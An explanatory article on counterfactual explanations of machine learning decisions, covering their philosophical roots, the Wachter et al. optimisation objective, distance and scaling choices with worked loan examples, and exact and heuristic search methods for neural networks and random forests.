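# Counterfactual explanations of machine learning decisions

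## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation of a machine learning decision is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the model to reach a different decision. Organisations use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, parole or medical treatment, and the people affected often cannot understand how a model reached its result. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving these people a counterfactual explanation instead of an account of how the model works. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells them: "If your income had been £45,000 you would have been offered a loan."

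A model here is a function that takes a list of features, such as income and number of missed payments, and returns a score. The lender picks a threshold and lends to anyone whose score reaches it. The model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches from refusing a loan to offering one.

An invented lender with a very simple model shows how the parts fit together. Its score is 2 × income (in thousands of pounds) + 5 × years in the current job − 10 × missed payments, and it lends at 100 or above. The applicant earns £30,000, has spent six years in her job and has missed two payments, so she scores 60 + 30 − 20 = 70. Her three figures are the factual input, written x. A counterfactual, written x′, is a changed input that the model decides differently, ideally the closest such input to x. The counterfactual explanation states the difference between x and x′ and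 gives it as a reason for the decision on x. This applicant has many counterfactuals, among them these:

| Input | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual input x | £30,000 | 6 | 2 | 70 | Refusal |
| Higher income | £45,000 | 6 | 2 | 100 | Offer |
| Longer in the job | £30,000 | 12 | 2 | 100 | Offer |
| Higher income, clean record | £35,000 | 6 | 0 | 100 | Offer |

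All three changed inputs are valid, meaning that the model returns the other decision for them. Researchers also judge a changed input by its proximity (how close it is to x under a chosen distance), sparsity (how few features change), plausibility (whether it resembles cases in the real data), and actionability (whether the person could bring the change about). The clean record does badly on actionability because she cannot undo a missed payment.

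Each counterfactual is a single point across the boundary, so it reveals very little of the boundary's shape. In this model the boundary is a flat plane through every input that scores 100, but in a neural network it can bend in all directions. Suppose a neighbour hears that £45,000 was enough. He earns that much and has also been in his job for six years, but he has missed three payments, so he scores 90 and the lender turns him down.

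### Why this rather than that

The case for counterfactual explanations rests largely on the idea that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrates this with a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to store food. Both can be right because they have different contrasts in mind. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

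Philosophers call the event that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, which keeps answers short. Tim Miller gives an example in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of ideas from philosophy and psychology that designers of AI systems could use. A program sorts pictures of small creatures into spiders, beetles, bees and flies, and someone asks why it labelled a picture a spider rather than a beetle. "Because it has eight legs, and beetles have six" is enough, with no need to mention eyes, wings or stingers. In the loan case, the foil is the offer, and the income of £45,000 is a different cause that would have produced it. Miller reserves the word "counterfactual" for changes of that sort.

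Lipton also argues that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we would often rather compare Smith with himself in a nearby world where he stayed well. We use Jones as a stand-in because nobody can observe that world. With a machine learning model, we can make the comparison directly. Anyone with access to the model can change one figure in an applicant's file, leave the rest alone and see what the model outputs.

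Not everyone accepts that all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people sometimes just want to know how something came about, with no implied foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) records a different objection from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, that even if causal explanations do involve contrasts, older theories of explanation can accommodate them, so the contrastive turn may be interesting but unnecessary. Neither objection matters much here, because a refused applicant clearly has a foil in mind, and it is enough that contrastive answers suit her question.

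The foil is harder to guess when a decision has more than two possible outcomes. For *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* (2026), Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people fifteen short stories about everyday events, such as a woman opening a window in a hot room. One group inferred the foil, the alternative that a person asking "why?" had in mind. Other groups judged which alternative was closest to what happened, which could have happened instead, or, before learning the outcome, which could happen next. The inferred foils correlated more strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (.82) than with judgments of what was closest (.62). The stories did not involve automated decisions, and the experiment concerned alternative outcomes, not alternative inputs. Still, the results suggest that a system with many possible outputs should not assume that the user's foil is the one closest to the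 actual output.

### From the closest world to the nearest input

The word "counterfactual" comes from the philosophy of language, where it refers to conditionals of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of them in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains it in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have been. The conditional is true if, among the worlds where A holds, C holds in all those closest to the actual world. To judge what would have happened if a glass had fallen, we ignore more distant worlds in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around it.

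Adding a detail to the "if" clause can therefore reverse the outcome. If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race, but if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I would have lost it. Similarly, the loan applicant gets her loan at £45,000, but not if she also has a third missed payment. We can rely on the loan sentence only if we assume that everything it leaves out stays the same.

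Wachter and colleagues connected this theory to machine learning through the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. They adapted this condition to say that if a person would not have believed p had some other fact q been false, then q helps to explain why she believes p. They then replaced the person with a model, the belief with the model's score, and q with the values of the features. A possible world is then a list of feature values, and the closest world is the input that changes the original values as little as possible.

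Lewis starts from an "if" clause and asks what would have followed, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from the outcome the applicant wanted and looks for an "if" clause that would have led to it. Running the model once is enough to check whether the resulting conditional is true of it. Closeness is now used to choose which of the many true conditionals to give the applicant.

That depends on similarity between worlds, the part of Lewis's theory that has always caused trouble. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that the theory gets an obvious case wrong. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis responded by ranking the kinds of similarity that count, but critics found counterexamples to the ranking too. According to Freiesleben (2020), in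 *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Lewis conceded that similarity was a weakness of his framework. But he did not consider its vagueness a defect because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he thought ordinary counterfactuals are also vague and a good theory should be vague in the same places.

To find the closest counterfactual, a programmer has to define a distance that settles whether £15,000 more income is a bigger change than six more years in a job. The lender's model does not contain the answer. Michael Morreau has argued formally that there is no unproblematic way to combine different respects of similarity into one overall measure. So "the closest counterfactual" always means the closest under the distance someone chose.

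### Three aims

Wachter and colleagues, writing with European data protection law in mind, wanted explanations to help the person concerned understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for a better result in future, assuming the model stays the same. They argued that none of this requires the lender to reveal the model's internal workings. Even the small neural network in one of their demonstrations had 941 weights, and reading them would not help an applicant with any of these aims.

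The loan sentence can serve all the aims at once. The applicant learns that her income was low enough to matter. If she actually earns £46,000, she has found an error in her file and can complain about it. If the recorded income is right, she has a higher income to aim for.

But a counterfactual that serves one aim may fail another. One that made the applicant ten years younger would be worthless as advice, but it might be the most useful thing she could learn if she suspects age discrimination. Wachter and colleagues saw a version of this problem. A single counterfactual may correctly identify a fact that the person cannot change, even though another change within her reach would also have worked. They proposed offering several varied counterfactuals. That helps, but it makes the explanation longer, and someone has to decide which ones to include.

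### What a feature-importance score adds

The main alternative for explaining a single decision is a feature-importance score, which assigns each feature a share of the result. One common method divides up the gap between the applicant's score and a typical applicant's. The invented lender's typical applicant earns £38,000, has been in the job for five years, has missed no payments and scores 101. Our applicant scores 31 points lower. Her missed payments account for −20, her income for −16, and her extra year in the job for +5.

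That list could mislead her about why she was refused. Missed payments come first, but with a spotless record and nothing else changed she would have scored 90, and the lender would still have refused her. Income comes second, yet a higher income alone would have got her the loan. The counterfactual shows her this, and how much higher her income had to be. It doesn't show that the missed payments lowered her score more than her income did, or that her time in the job raised it. Someone checking whether the lender weighs these factors sensibly would want the importance scores.

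Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, draw a sharper distinction between why a decision was made and what the person can do about it. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage to a woman called Alice. They write that "Your credit score was too low" tells her why, while a counterfactual tells her what she can do about it. On the contrastive view, a counterfactual can also tell her why, because "your income was £30,000 and not £45,000" explains why she got a refusal rather than an offer. Their distinction is sound if "why" means how the model weighed all its inputs.

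Some methods compute importance scores by fitting a simple model that imitates a complicated one near the person's input. Wachter and colleagues found that these simple models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even when there is only one variable. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it is checked on the complicated model itself.

### Three ideas that are easy to confuse with it

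A semifactual explanation describes a change to the input that would not change the decision. It uses "even if" where a counterfactual explanation uses "if". A true semifactual for this applicant is "Even if you had never missed a payment, the lender would have refused you", which can spare her wasted effort. From a semifactual at £40,000 and a counterfactual at £45,000, she can also tell that the decision changes somewhere between the two amounts, as long as nothing else in her file changes.

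Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a test of whether a model discriminates. It imagines the same person with a different race or sex and requires the decision to stay the same. A counterfactual explanation instead looks for changes to the input that would change the decision. Verma and colleagues point out that if a counterfactual differs from x only in the applicant's race, the model is biased. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model is unbiased, since a model may use race and still have a nearer counterfactual that changes only income. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistics were better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

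Causal counterfactuals, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines them, describe what would happen in the world if someone intervened in it. They need a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable is determined by its causes. To work out the effect of an action, one sets the variable to its new value regardless of its usual causes, then recalculates everything it affects. Suppose the applicant could reach £45,000 only by changing employers. Her years in the current job would then drop to zero, and her new score would be 90 + 0 − 20 = 70, the same as before. The sentence "if your income had been £45,000 you would have got the loan" is therefore false as a prediction of what would happen if she took the better-paid job, even though it is true of the model with her other figures held fixed.

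Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. One use they had in mind was checking a file for mistakes. Treating each figure separately is reasonable there, because a typing error in the income box doesn't change the years of employment. It is a poor assumption for someone deciding whether to quit her job, because quitting could change both figures.

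## The objective: the smallest change that alters the decision

Before a computer can search for the closest counterfactual, a programmer has to write the task as something to minimise. The most direct form treats the decision as a constraint:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here f is the model, y′ is the outcome the person wanted, and d is the distance between the factual input x and a candidate x′. The solution is the input nearest to x for which the model gives y′. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, call this the classic definition and say it is still widely used.

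Wachter and colleagues put both requirements into a single sum, to minimise over x′ and maximise over λ:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this version, f(x′) is a score and y′ is the score the person needs. The first term penalises missing that score, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of that penalty relative to distance. Maximising over λ turns the sum back into the constrained problem. The penalty for any miss grows without limit as λ grows, so the minimum must lie at a candidate that hits the score exactly. In practice, the computer raises λ in steps and stops when the miss is small enough.

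Papers differ on which term λ multiplies. Artelt and colleagues multiply the distance by λ, as do Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. In this version, a larger λ keeps x′ closer to x but lets its score be further from the target, so users have to lower λ to reach the target.

### How the search runs

Training a neural network means holding the training examples fixed and adjusting the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the error. The search for a counterfactual freezes the weights and adjusts the input instead. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the sum would change if each feature rose slightly. The procedure goes as follows:

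1. Start from a random input and a small λ.
2. Compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the features, move the input a small step downhill, and repeat until it settles.
3. Run the model on the result. If the score is still too far from y′, raise λ and descend again.
4. Repeat the whole search from other random inputs and keep the best result.

Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well. Models without usable gradients, such as decision trees, need other search methods.

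The restarts are needed because a neural network's score can rise and fall many times across the space of inputs, so a search that only goes downhill may stop at a minimum that is not the lowest one. Wachter and colleagues suggested that these different minima could also supply the varied counterfactuals they wanted to offer people. But one of them, Russell, later noted in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) that with a linear model the sum has only one minimum for any given λ, so every restart reaches the same minimum.

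### A loan application worked in full

Because a linear model has a single minimum, its closest counterfactual can be worked out by hand. Suppose a second invented lender computes this score, with money in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who reaches 3:

score = 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 0.4 × open loans

An applicant earns £40,000, has £4,000 in savings and has one open loan. She scores 2.0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, so she is 1 point short.

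Write w for the list of weights (0.05, 0.10, −0.4), δ for the list of changes to her three figures, and m for the gap of 1 point. The changes must satisfy w·δ = m, which means that the weighted changes add up to the gap. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Any δ splits into a part that points along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds length but leaves the score alone, so the shortest δ has none of it and must be a multiple of w. Putting δ = k·w into the condition gives k = m/‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The closest counterfactual therefore lies at

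δ = (m/‖w‖²)·w

Pawelczyk and colleagues give the same formula, and *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives an equivalent one with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for minimising under a constraint. In this example ‖w‖² = 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.1725. The changes are £290 more income, £580 more savings and 2.3 fewer loans, which is impossible because she has only one loan.

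The problem is the units. The formula treats one loan as equal to £1,000 because each is a change of 1 in the lender's records. Closing a loan also moves the score eight times as far as an extra £1,000 of income, so nearly all of the change is in the number of loans. If the lender recorded money in tens of thousands of pounds, the same formula would give about £3,500 more income, £7,100 more savings and 0.3 fewer loans, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

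The usual remedy is to divide each change by a scale that reflects how much the feature varies from person to person. With scales of 15 for income, 5 for savings and 1 for loans, £15,000 of income, £5,000 of savings and one loan each count as one unit of change. The effects of one unit on the score, written a, are then 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 for income, 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 for savings and −0.4 × 1 = −0.4 for loans. The earlier argument about right angles still applies, with a in place of w. The squares of the numbers in a add up to 0.9725, so the changes in scaled units are a/0.9725, or 0.77, 0.51 and −0.41. Multiplying by the scales gives about £11,600 more income, £2,600 more savings and 0.4 fewer loans.

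Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them. One unit of change moves the score by at most 0.75, the largest entry in a, so the applicant needs at least 1/0.75 = 1.33 units. She can achieve that minimum only by putting the entire change into income, where 1.33 units is £20,000. In general, the closed-form solution puts the whole change into the feature with the largest weight times scale, and the size of the change is the gap divided by that feature's weight.

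| Distance | Income | Savings | Open loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, unscaled | +£290 | +£580 | −2.3 |
| Manhattan, unscaled | no change | no change | −2.5 |
| Euclidean, scaled | +£11,600 | +£2,600 | −0.4 |
| Manhattan, scaled | +£20,000 | no change | no change |
| Largest single change, scaled | +£9,100 | +£3,000 | −0.6 |

The changes in each row bring the score to exactly 3. The last row uses a distance that counts only the largest scaled change, and minimizing it makes all three scaled changes equal at 0.61 units.

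The Euclidean and Manhattan rows differ because Euclidean distance squares each change. With squaring, the first small change to a feature adds almost nothing to the total and each further step adds more, so the smallest total comes from spreading the change over every feature that affects the score. Under Manhattan distance each step adds the same amount, so the smallest total comes from changing only the most effective feature. This keeps the explanation short, but it can change abruptly when the scales change. If the lender had estimated the scale for savings as 8 instead of 5, a unit of savings would move the score by 0.8, and the Manhattan answer would switch from £20,000 more income to £10,000 more savings. The Euclidean answer would only shift, to about £8,300 of income, £4,700 of savings and 0.3 of a loan.

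Counting the changed features is not enough to pick an answer, because she could reach 3 by changing only her income (£20,000 more) or only her savings (£10,000 more). Verma and colleagues therefore describe the count as a term that a programmer can add to the sum alongside the distance.

### What λ does to the answer

The closed forms above solve the constrained problem. The penalty form approaches the same answers as λ grows but always stops short of them. When the score is exactly 3, the penalty is at its minimum and has zero slope, but the distance term still decreases towards the applicant's real figures, so the search stops before the score reaches 3. With squared Euclidean distance and the same scales, the score falls short by 1/(1 + 0.9725λ). With Manhattan distance, it falls short by 1/(1.5λ) when λ is above 0.67, and below that value the search does not move her figures at all.

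| λ | Score reached, squared Euclidean | Score reached, Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The lender would refuse every applicant in this table. Programmers deal with this by setting a tolerance. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), for example, applies the same sum to credit decisions and raises λ until the score is within a chosen margin of the target. But a score of 2.99 is within a margin of 0.01 and still gets a refusal. Aiming slightly above the threshold avoids this, as does moving the final answer a little further across the boundary.

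Many programs keep λ fixed instead of raising it. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (Kinjo, 2026) gives three reasons why this is popular: the constrained problem is often hard to solve, an exact constraint may have no solution when the model is nonlinear or noisy, and λ can be naturally read as the trade-off between reaching the goal and keeping the change feasible. The last reason suits someone exploring a model better than someone advising an applicant. At λ = 1, the adviser would tell her that about £5,700 more income, £1,300 more savings and a fifth of a loan less are a good compromise, but these changes would still leave her half a point short.

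Russell warns that a large λ also makes optimisers unstable, because it turns the sum into a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. Manhattan distance makes this worse because its sparse solutions lie at kinks, points where the slope changes abruptly. For linear models, Russell went back to the constrained form and used a different kind of solver. That version also requires the score to reach or pass the threshold, rather than equal it, because a feature that changes in whole steps can carry the input over the boundary. For instance, closing a loan adds 0.4 to the applicant's score all at once.

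### How to choose the scales

The standard deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the average, is an obvious scale, but a few extreme values can inflate it. Incomes of £20,000, £30,000, £35,000, £45,000 and £50,000 have a standard deviation of about £10,700. If the top earner makes £500,000 instead, it rises to about £187,000. A raise of £20,000 then counts as a tiny change, so the search will make nearly all of its changes to income.

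The median absolute deviation is less sensitive to extreme values. For income, it is the median of people's distances from the median income. In both versions of the example, the median income is £35,000 and the median absolute deviation is £10,000, regardless of the top earner's fortune. In their 2018 published version, Wachter and colleagues divided the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and added up the results, which gives a scaled Manhattan distance.

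This scale fails for yes/no features. Russell points out that their median absolute deviation is zero, because more than half of people usually share the more common value and so are at zero distance from the median. Dividing by zero makes any change to the feature count as infinitely large. The same happens with a count such as missed payments if most people have none. A lender that used the scale without checking would never produce a counterfactual that changes race, and might take this as a sign that race played no part in its decisions. For yes/no features, Russell instead uses the standard deviation, adjusted to be comparable with the scales of the other features.

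Some columns don't have a single scale. Russell's example is a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, in which one column records the months since a person last fell behind on a debt. Values of zero or more are months, but −7, −8 and −9 are codes for situations such as having no credit record, so going from −7 to −8 is a change of category, not of one month. Russell splits such a column into one feature for the months and a yes/no feature for each code, with rules that stop the search from switching on two codes at once.

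### The law-school and diabetes experiments

Wachter and colleagues ran into the problem of units in their first experiment. They trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and law-school entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to change for the network to predict exactly 0, which represents the average student. For an above-average student, the counterfactual therefore describes a worse result.

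They describe the network as having two hidden layers of 20 neurons and report 941 weights. With three inputs and one output, that network would have 521 weights. Reaching 941 would take a third layer of 20, so one of the figures must be a mistake.

The first preprint, from 2017, begins with unscaled Euclidean distance. The data code race as 0 or 1, but the search let it take any value and returned counterfactuals with race at −0.65, 0.49, 0.53 and 2.02. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would have corrected −0.65 and 2.02 but left 0.49 and 0.53 unchanged. Wachter and colleagues ran each search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept whichever result was closer.

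Race now stayed the same, but the grades changed even more. One student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 30.5, and her counterfactual had 4.4 and 31.2, although American averages usually stop at 4.0. Another student's average fell from 3.9 to 1.2. A one-point change in either feature counted the same, even though a grade point is a far bigger difference between students, because grade averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. When each change was divided by the feature's standard deviation, the first student kept her average of 3.3 and needed 33.0 in the exam. Three of the four students kept their averages, and the fourth student's changed by a tenth of a point.

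All four students in the preprint's table have race coded as 0. The published version adds Black students, coded as 1. One of them has an average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. With scaled Euclidean distance and race restricted to 0 or 1, the counterfactual for this student has an average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4 and race changed to 0. So the preprint's observation that the search never suggested changing race depended on which students were in the table.

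The formula for scaled Euclidean distance in the published version appears to contain another slip. It divides each squared change by the standard deviation, but the units cancel when the divisor is the standard deviation squared. This can change the result. In the loan example, the printed formula would lead to about £3,000 more income, £2,000 more savings and 1.6 fewer loans, which is still impossible for someone with one loan.

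Fixing a feature at each permitted value, as was done with race, also works for the loan applicant, who cannot close 0.4 of a loan. Rounding that figure to zero would leave her with a score of 2.84 and a second refusal. If the search keeps her loan open, it finds that she needs about £13,800 more income and £3,100 more savings, at a distance of 1.11. If it closes the loan, she needs only about £8,300 more income and £1,800 more savings, but the distance is 1.20, so the first result is closer. The number of combinations to try grows very quickly, however, when there are many such features.

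For their second experiment, Wachter and colleagues used medical records of Native American women of the Pima people to train a similar network that outputs a risk of diabetes between 0 and 1. Its inputs include age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They asked what would have to be different for the risk to be 0.5, this time using Manhattan distance to keep the number of changes small. They also kept each variable within the range found in the training data, a first step towards realistic counterfactuals.

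Each result fit in a sentence. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. Another would have had the same score with a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. These sentences omit the women's actual values, so a reader cannot tell whether their insulin would have had to rise or fall. Wachter and colleagues report that the counterfactuals "tend to be sparse" but give three women as examples rather than a count across the dataset. The closed form for a linear model gives a firmer reason to expect sparsity.

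### Is there a right distance?

Manhattan distance has become the most common distance measure in research on counterfactual explanations, according to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) defends it as a measure of effort. If features are independent, the total effort is plausibly the sum of the effort needed to change each feature, which grows in proportion to the size of the change. People can also work on only a few things at a time, which favours changing few features even when the total effort is greater.

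The assumption that effort is proportional to the size of the change is doubtful for incomes. Most people would find a raise of £20,000 more than twice as hard to get as one of £10,000, and squaring the changes reflects that better. The assumption that features change independently is also doubtful, since a better-paid job may bring higher savings.

Kinjo proves that minimising the penalty form with a fixed λ is the same as finding the most probable counterfactual, provided one starts from a probability distribution in which changes become less likely with distance. Squared Euclidean distance corresponds to the normal distribution, and Manhattan distance to the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at no change and makes large changes more likely than the normal does. Choosing a distance therefore amounts to stating which changes one expects. Kinjo stresses that the user specifies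 this distribution and that it doesn't describe how the data arose, so the proof doesn't establish which distance to use.

Wachter and colleagues considered the Laplace distribution a sensible model of errors in a person's file. It allows for large changes, so it suits mistakes such as an extra digit. This is a reason to use Manhattan distance when an applicant wants to know which entry to check, but not when she wants to know what to do next.

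*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists several other distances and notes that the choice significantly affects results. Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations, so raising income and savings together counts as a smaller change if they usually rise together. Gower distance handles data that mixes numbers and categories, and some researchers measure how far a change would move someone up the ranking of all applicants. Pixel-by-pixel distances work poorly for images. SLDS LMU's *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs) Methods & Discussion*, a set of university course slides, adds that the right choice also depends on the audience, since an explanation with few changes suits the person affected but not an auditor looking for bias.

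Artelt and colleagues observe that many toolboxes default to a general-purpose distance, such as Euclidean or Manhattan, even though how hard a change is to make depends heavily on the setting. Benchmarks encourage the same choice. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that they usually score methods by Manhattan, Euclidean or Gower distance. A method that minimises a distance designed for lending, perhaps after interviews with borrowers about what they find hard to change, is bound to score worse than one that minimises the benchmark's own distance.

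## Search methods and the cost of an exact answer

Gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the input. A decision tree sends each applicant through yes/no questions to a leaf that holds the decision, so its output stays the same until a figure crosses a threshold, then jumps. An outsider who can only submit files to a model and read the decisions has no gradients to follow either. Other search methods work in these cases. Some are fast, and others are slower but prove that no closer counterfactual exists.

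### Searching with outputs alone

Anyone who holds past files can look through them for the most similar person who got the other decision. This avoids a search over hypothetical cases, but the closest match may still be very different if nobody similar with that decision is on file.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues designed Growing Spheres for someone who has neither past files nor any knowledge of the model, and described it in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017). It works as follows:

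1. Put all features on the same scale and draw many random inputs from a small ball around x.
2. If any of them gets the other decision, halve the radius and draw again, until none does. Otherwise the search might miss a nearer stretch of the boundary.
3. Draw from thin shells further and further out until an input gets the other decision, and keep the closest one.
4. Reset the feature that changed least to its original value and run the model again. Repeat until the decision switches back, then return the last input that still had the other decision.

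The lender in the previous section computes a score of 0.05 × income + 0.10 × savings − 0.4 × open loans, with money in thousands of pounds. The applicant scores 2 and needs 3. Suppose the search finds an input in one of its shells with £13,500 more income, £3,500 more savings and 0.3 fewer loans, which scores 3.145. Resetting the loans to their original value lowers the score to 3.025, which is still enough. Resetting the savings as well would lower it to 2.675, which is too low, so the search returns the changes to income and savings. Their scaled Euclidean distance is 1.14, slightly more than the 1.11 of the closest answer that keeps her loan open.

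Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether an online article would be popular. For one article, changing two features was enough to change the prediction. They drew 10,000 inputs per shell and made each shell 0.001 wide. Reaching a boundary 0.1 away would therefore take about a million runs of the model, which is feasible for a lender using its own model but not for a refused applicant.

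A genetic search instead keeps a population of changed inputs. It scores each one by how far it misses the target and how far it lies from x, then discards the worst. It makes new candidates by mixing the features of two survivors and altering a few at random. The process repeats for many generations. The search can handle categories such as job type because it doesn't need a slope. According to Artelt and colleagues, evolutionary methods like this are the most popular choice for categorical features, but they usually can't guarantee finding the closest counterfactual.

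### Proving that nothing closer exists

A lender needs that guarantee to avoid asking too much of applicants. For a linear model, a mixed-integer program can provide it. This is an optimisation problem in which some quantities can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule. For our applicant, this gives the earlier answer that closes 0.4 of a loan, at a distance of 1.01, so no permitted answer can be closer. The solver then splits the problem into the two cases from the previous section, loan open and loan closed, and keeps the closer answer, at 1.11.

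With one loan, checking both cases by hand is just as quick, but thirty yes/no features have over a billion combinations. The solver can discard a whole group of combinations if the group's relaxed answer is further away than a permitted answer already found, because the group then cannot contain the closest answer. Russell used this kind of solver for linear models, with Manhattan distance to keep the whole program linear.

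Karimi, Barthe and colleagues extended the guarantee to neural networks and random forests in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019). Their method, MACE, translates the model into logic. In a ReLU network, for example, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. MACE writes this as "either the sum is at least zero and the output equals it, or the sum is negative and the output is zero". It also requires that the decision differ from the original and that the distance be at most δ. A logic solver then either finds an input that meets every condition or proves that none exists.

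Distances run from 0 to 1, and MACE starts with δ = 0.5. If the solver finds a counterfactual within that distance, MACE tries 0.25 next, and if not, 0.75. Each run halves the range of possible distances to the nearest counterfactual, so ten runs narrow it to less than 0.001. The user gets a counterfactual and a proof that no other is closer by more than that margin.

Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on 500 people with unfavourable decisions from each of three datasets, and it found a counterfactual for every one. For a random forest trained on Adult, a set of census records, its counterfactuals were on average 81% closer to the original person under Manhattan distance than the most similar real person with the other decision. On the bail dataset COMPAS they were only 6% closer, probably because COMPAS has few features and most combinations of them already occur in the data. Karimi and colleagues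 tested only small neural networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, and left larger models to future work.

### Searching a forest box by box

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, which divide the space of inputs into boxes, and all inputs in the same box get the same decision. The closest counterfactual is therefore the nearest point of the nearest box with the other decision.

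Imagine a lender whose forest has three trees and approves anyone with at least two votes. The income tree votes yes above £45,000, and the savings tree votes yes above £8,000. The mixed tree votes yes if income is above £38,000 and savings are above £5,000. These thresholds make nine boxes, with the following numbers of votes:

| | Savings up to £5,000 | £5,000 to £8,000 | Above £8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
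| Income up to £38,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| £38,000 to £45,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Above £45,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Our applicant earns £40,000 and has £4,000 in savings, so she gets no votes. The nearest box with two votes begins just above £45,000 of income and £5,000 of savings. On the same scales as before, the Manhattan distance to that box is 0.53.

A heuristic called Feature Tweaking looks for changes that flip a single tree, then checks whether they also change the forest's decision. Flipping the income tree or the mixed tree produces only one vote. Flipping the savings tree also flips the mixed tree, so £4,000 more in savings is a valid answer, but its distance is 0.80, which is 50% more than necessary.

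Three trees are easy to search by hand, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the size of the forest. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) do most of the computation in advance. Their program compresses the forest into an equivalent set of boxes and arranges them in an index that groups neighbouring boxes. For each applicant, it opens the nearest group first. It stops when the best box found is at least as close as every unopened group, which proves that the answer is optimal.

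They compared this with other methods on forests of 100 trees. These are the results for 1,000 queries on one medical dataset, where a distance of 1.0 is the true minimum:

| Method | Preparation (seconds) | 1,000 answers (seconds) | Failures | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual maps | 467 | 32 | 0% | 1.0 |
| OCEAN, a mixed-integer program | 14 | 42,983 | 0% | 1.0 |
| EECE, a heuristic | 16 | 29 | 0% | 1.1 |
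| LIRE, a heuristic | 16 | 2 | 0% | 2.4 |
| DiCE, random sampling | none | 1,278 | 1% | 4.4 |
| Feature Tweaking | none | 178 | 79% | 3.2 |

OCEAN took about twelve hours. Its answers were so slow that the map made up for its longer preparation after only 11 queries. On a breast cancer dataset, where OCEAN needed about a second per answer, the map needed around 500 queries to do so. EECE looks like a good compromise here, although its average distance on a dataset of seed measurements was 2.3 times the minimum. Only an exact method can identify which applicants receive counterfactuals that are farther away than necessary.

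Preparation becomes the bottleneck as forests grow. With 1,000 deeper trees on the breast cancer data, it took nearly two hours. A variant that stops after a million boxes cut this to three minutes. Because the unexplored part of the space might contain a counterfactual, an answer counts as proven only if it is at least as close as that part. Every answer in the tests met this condition.

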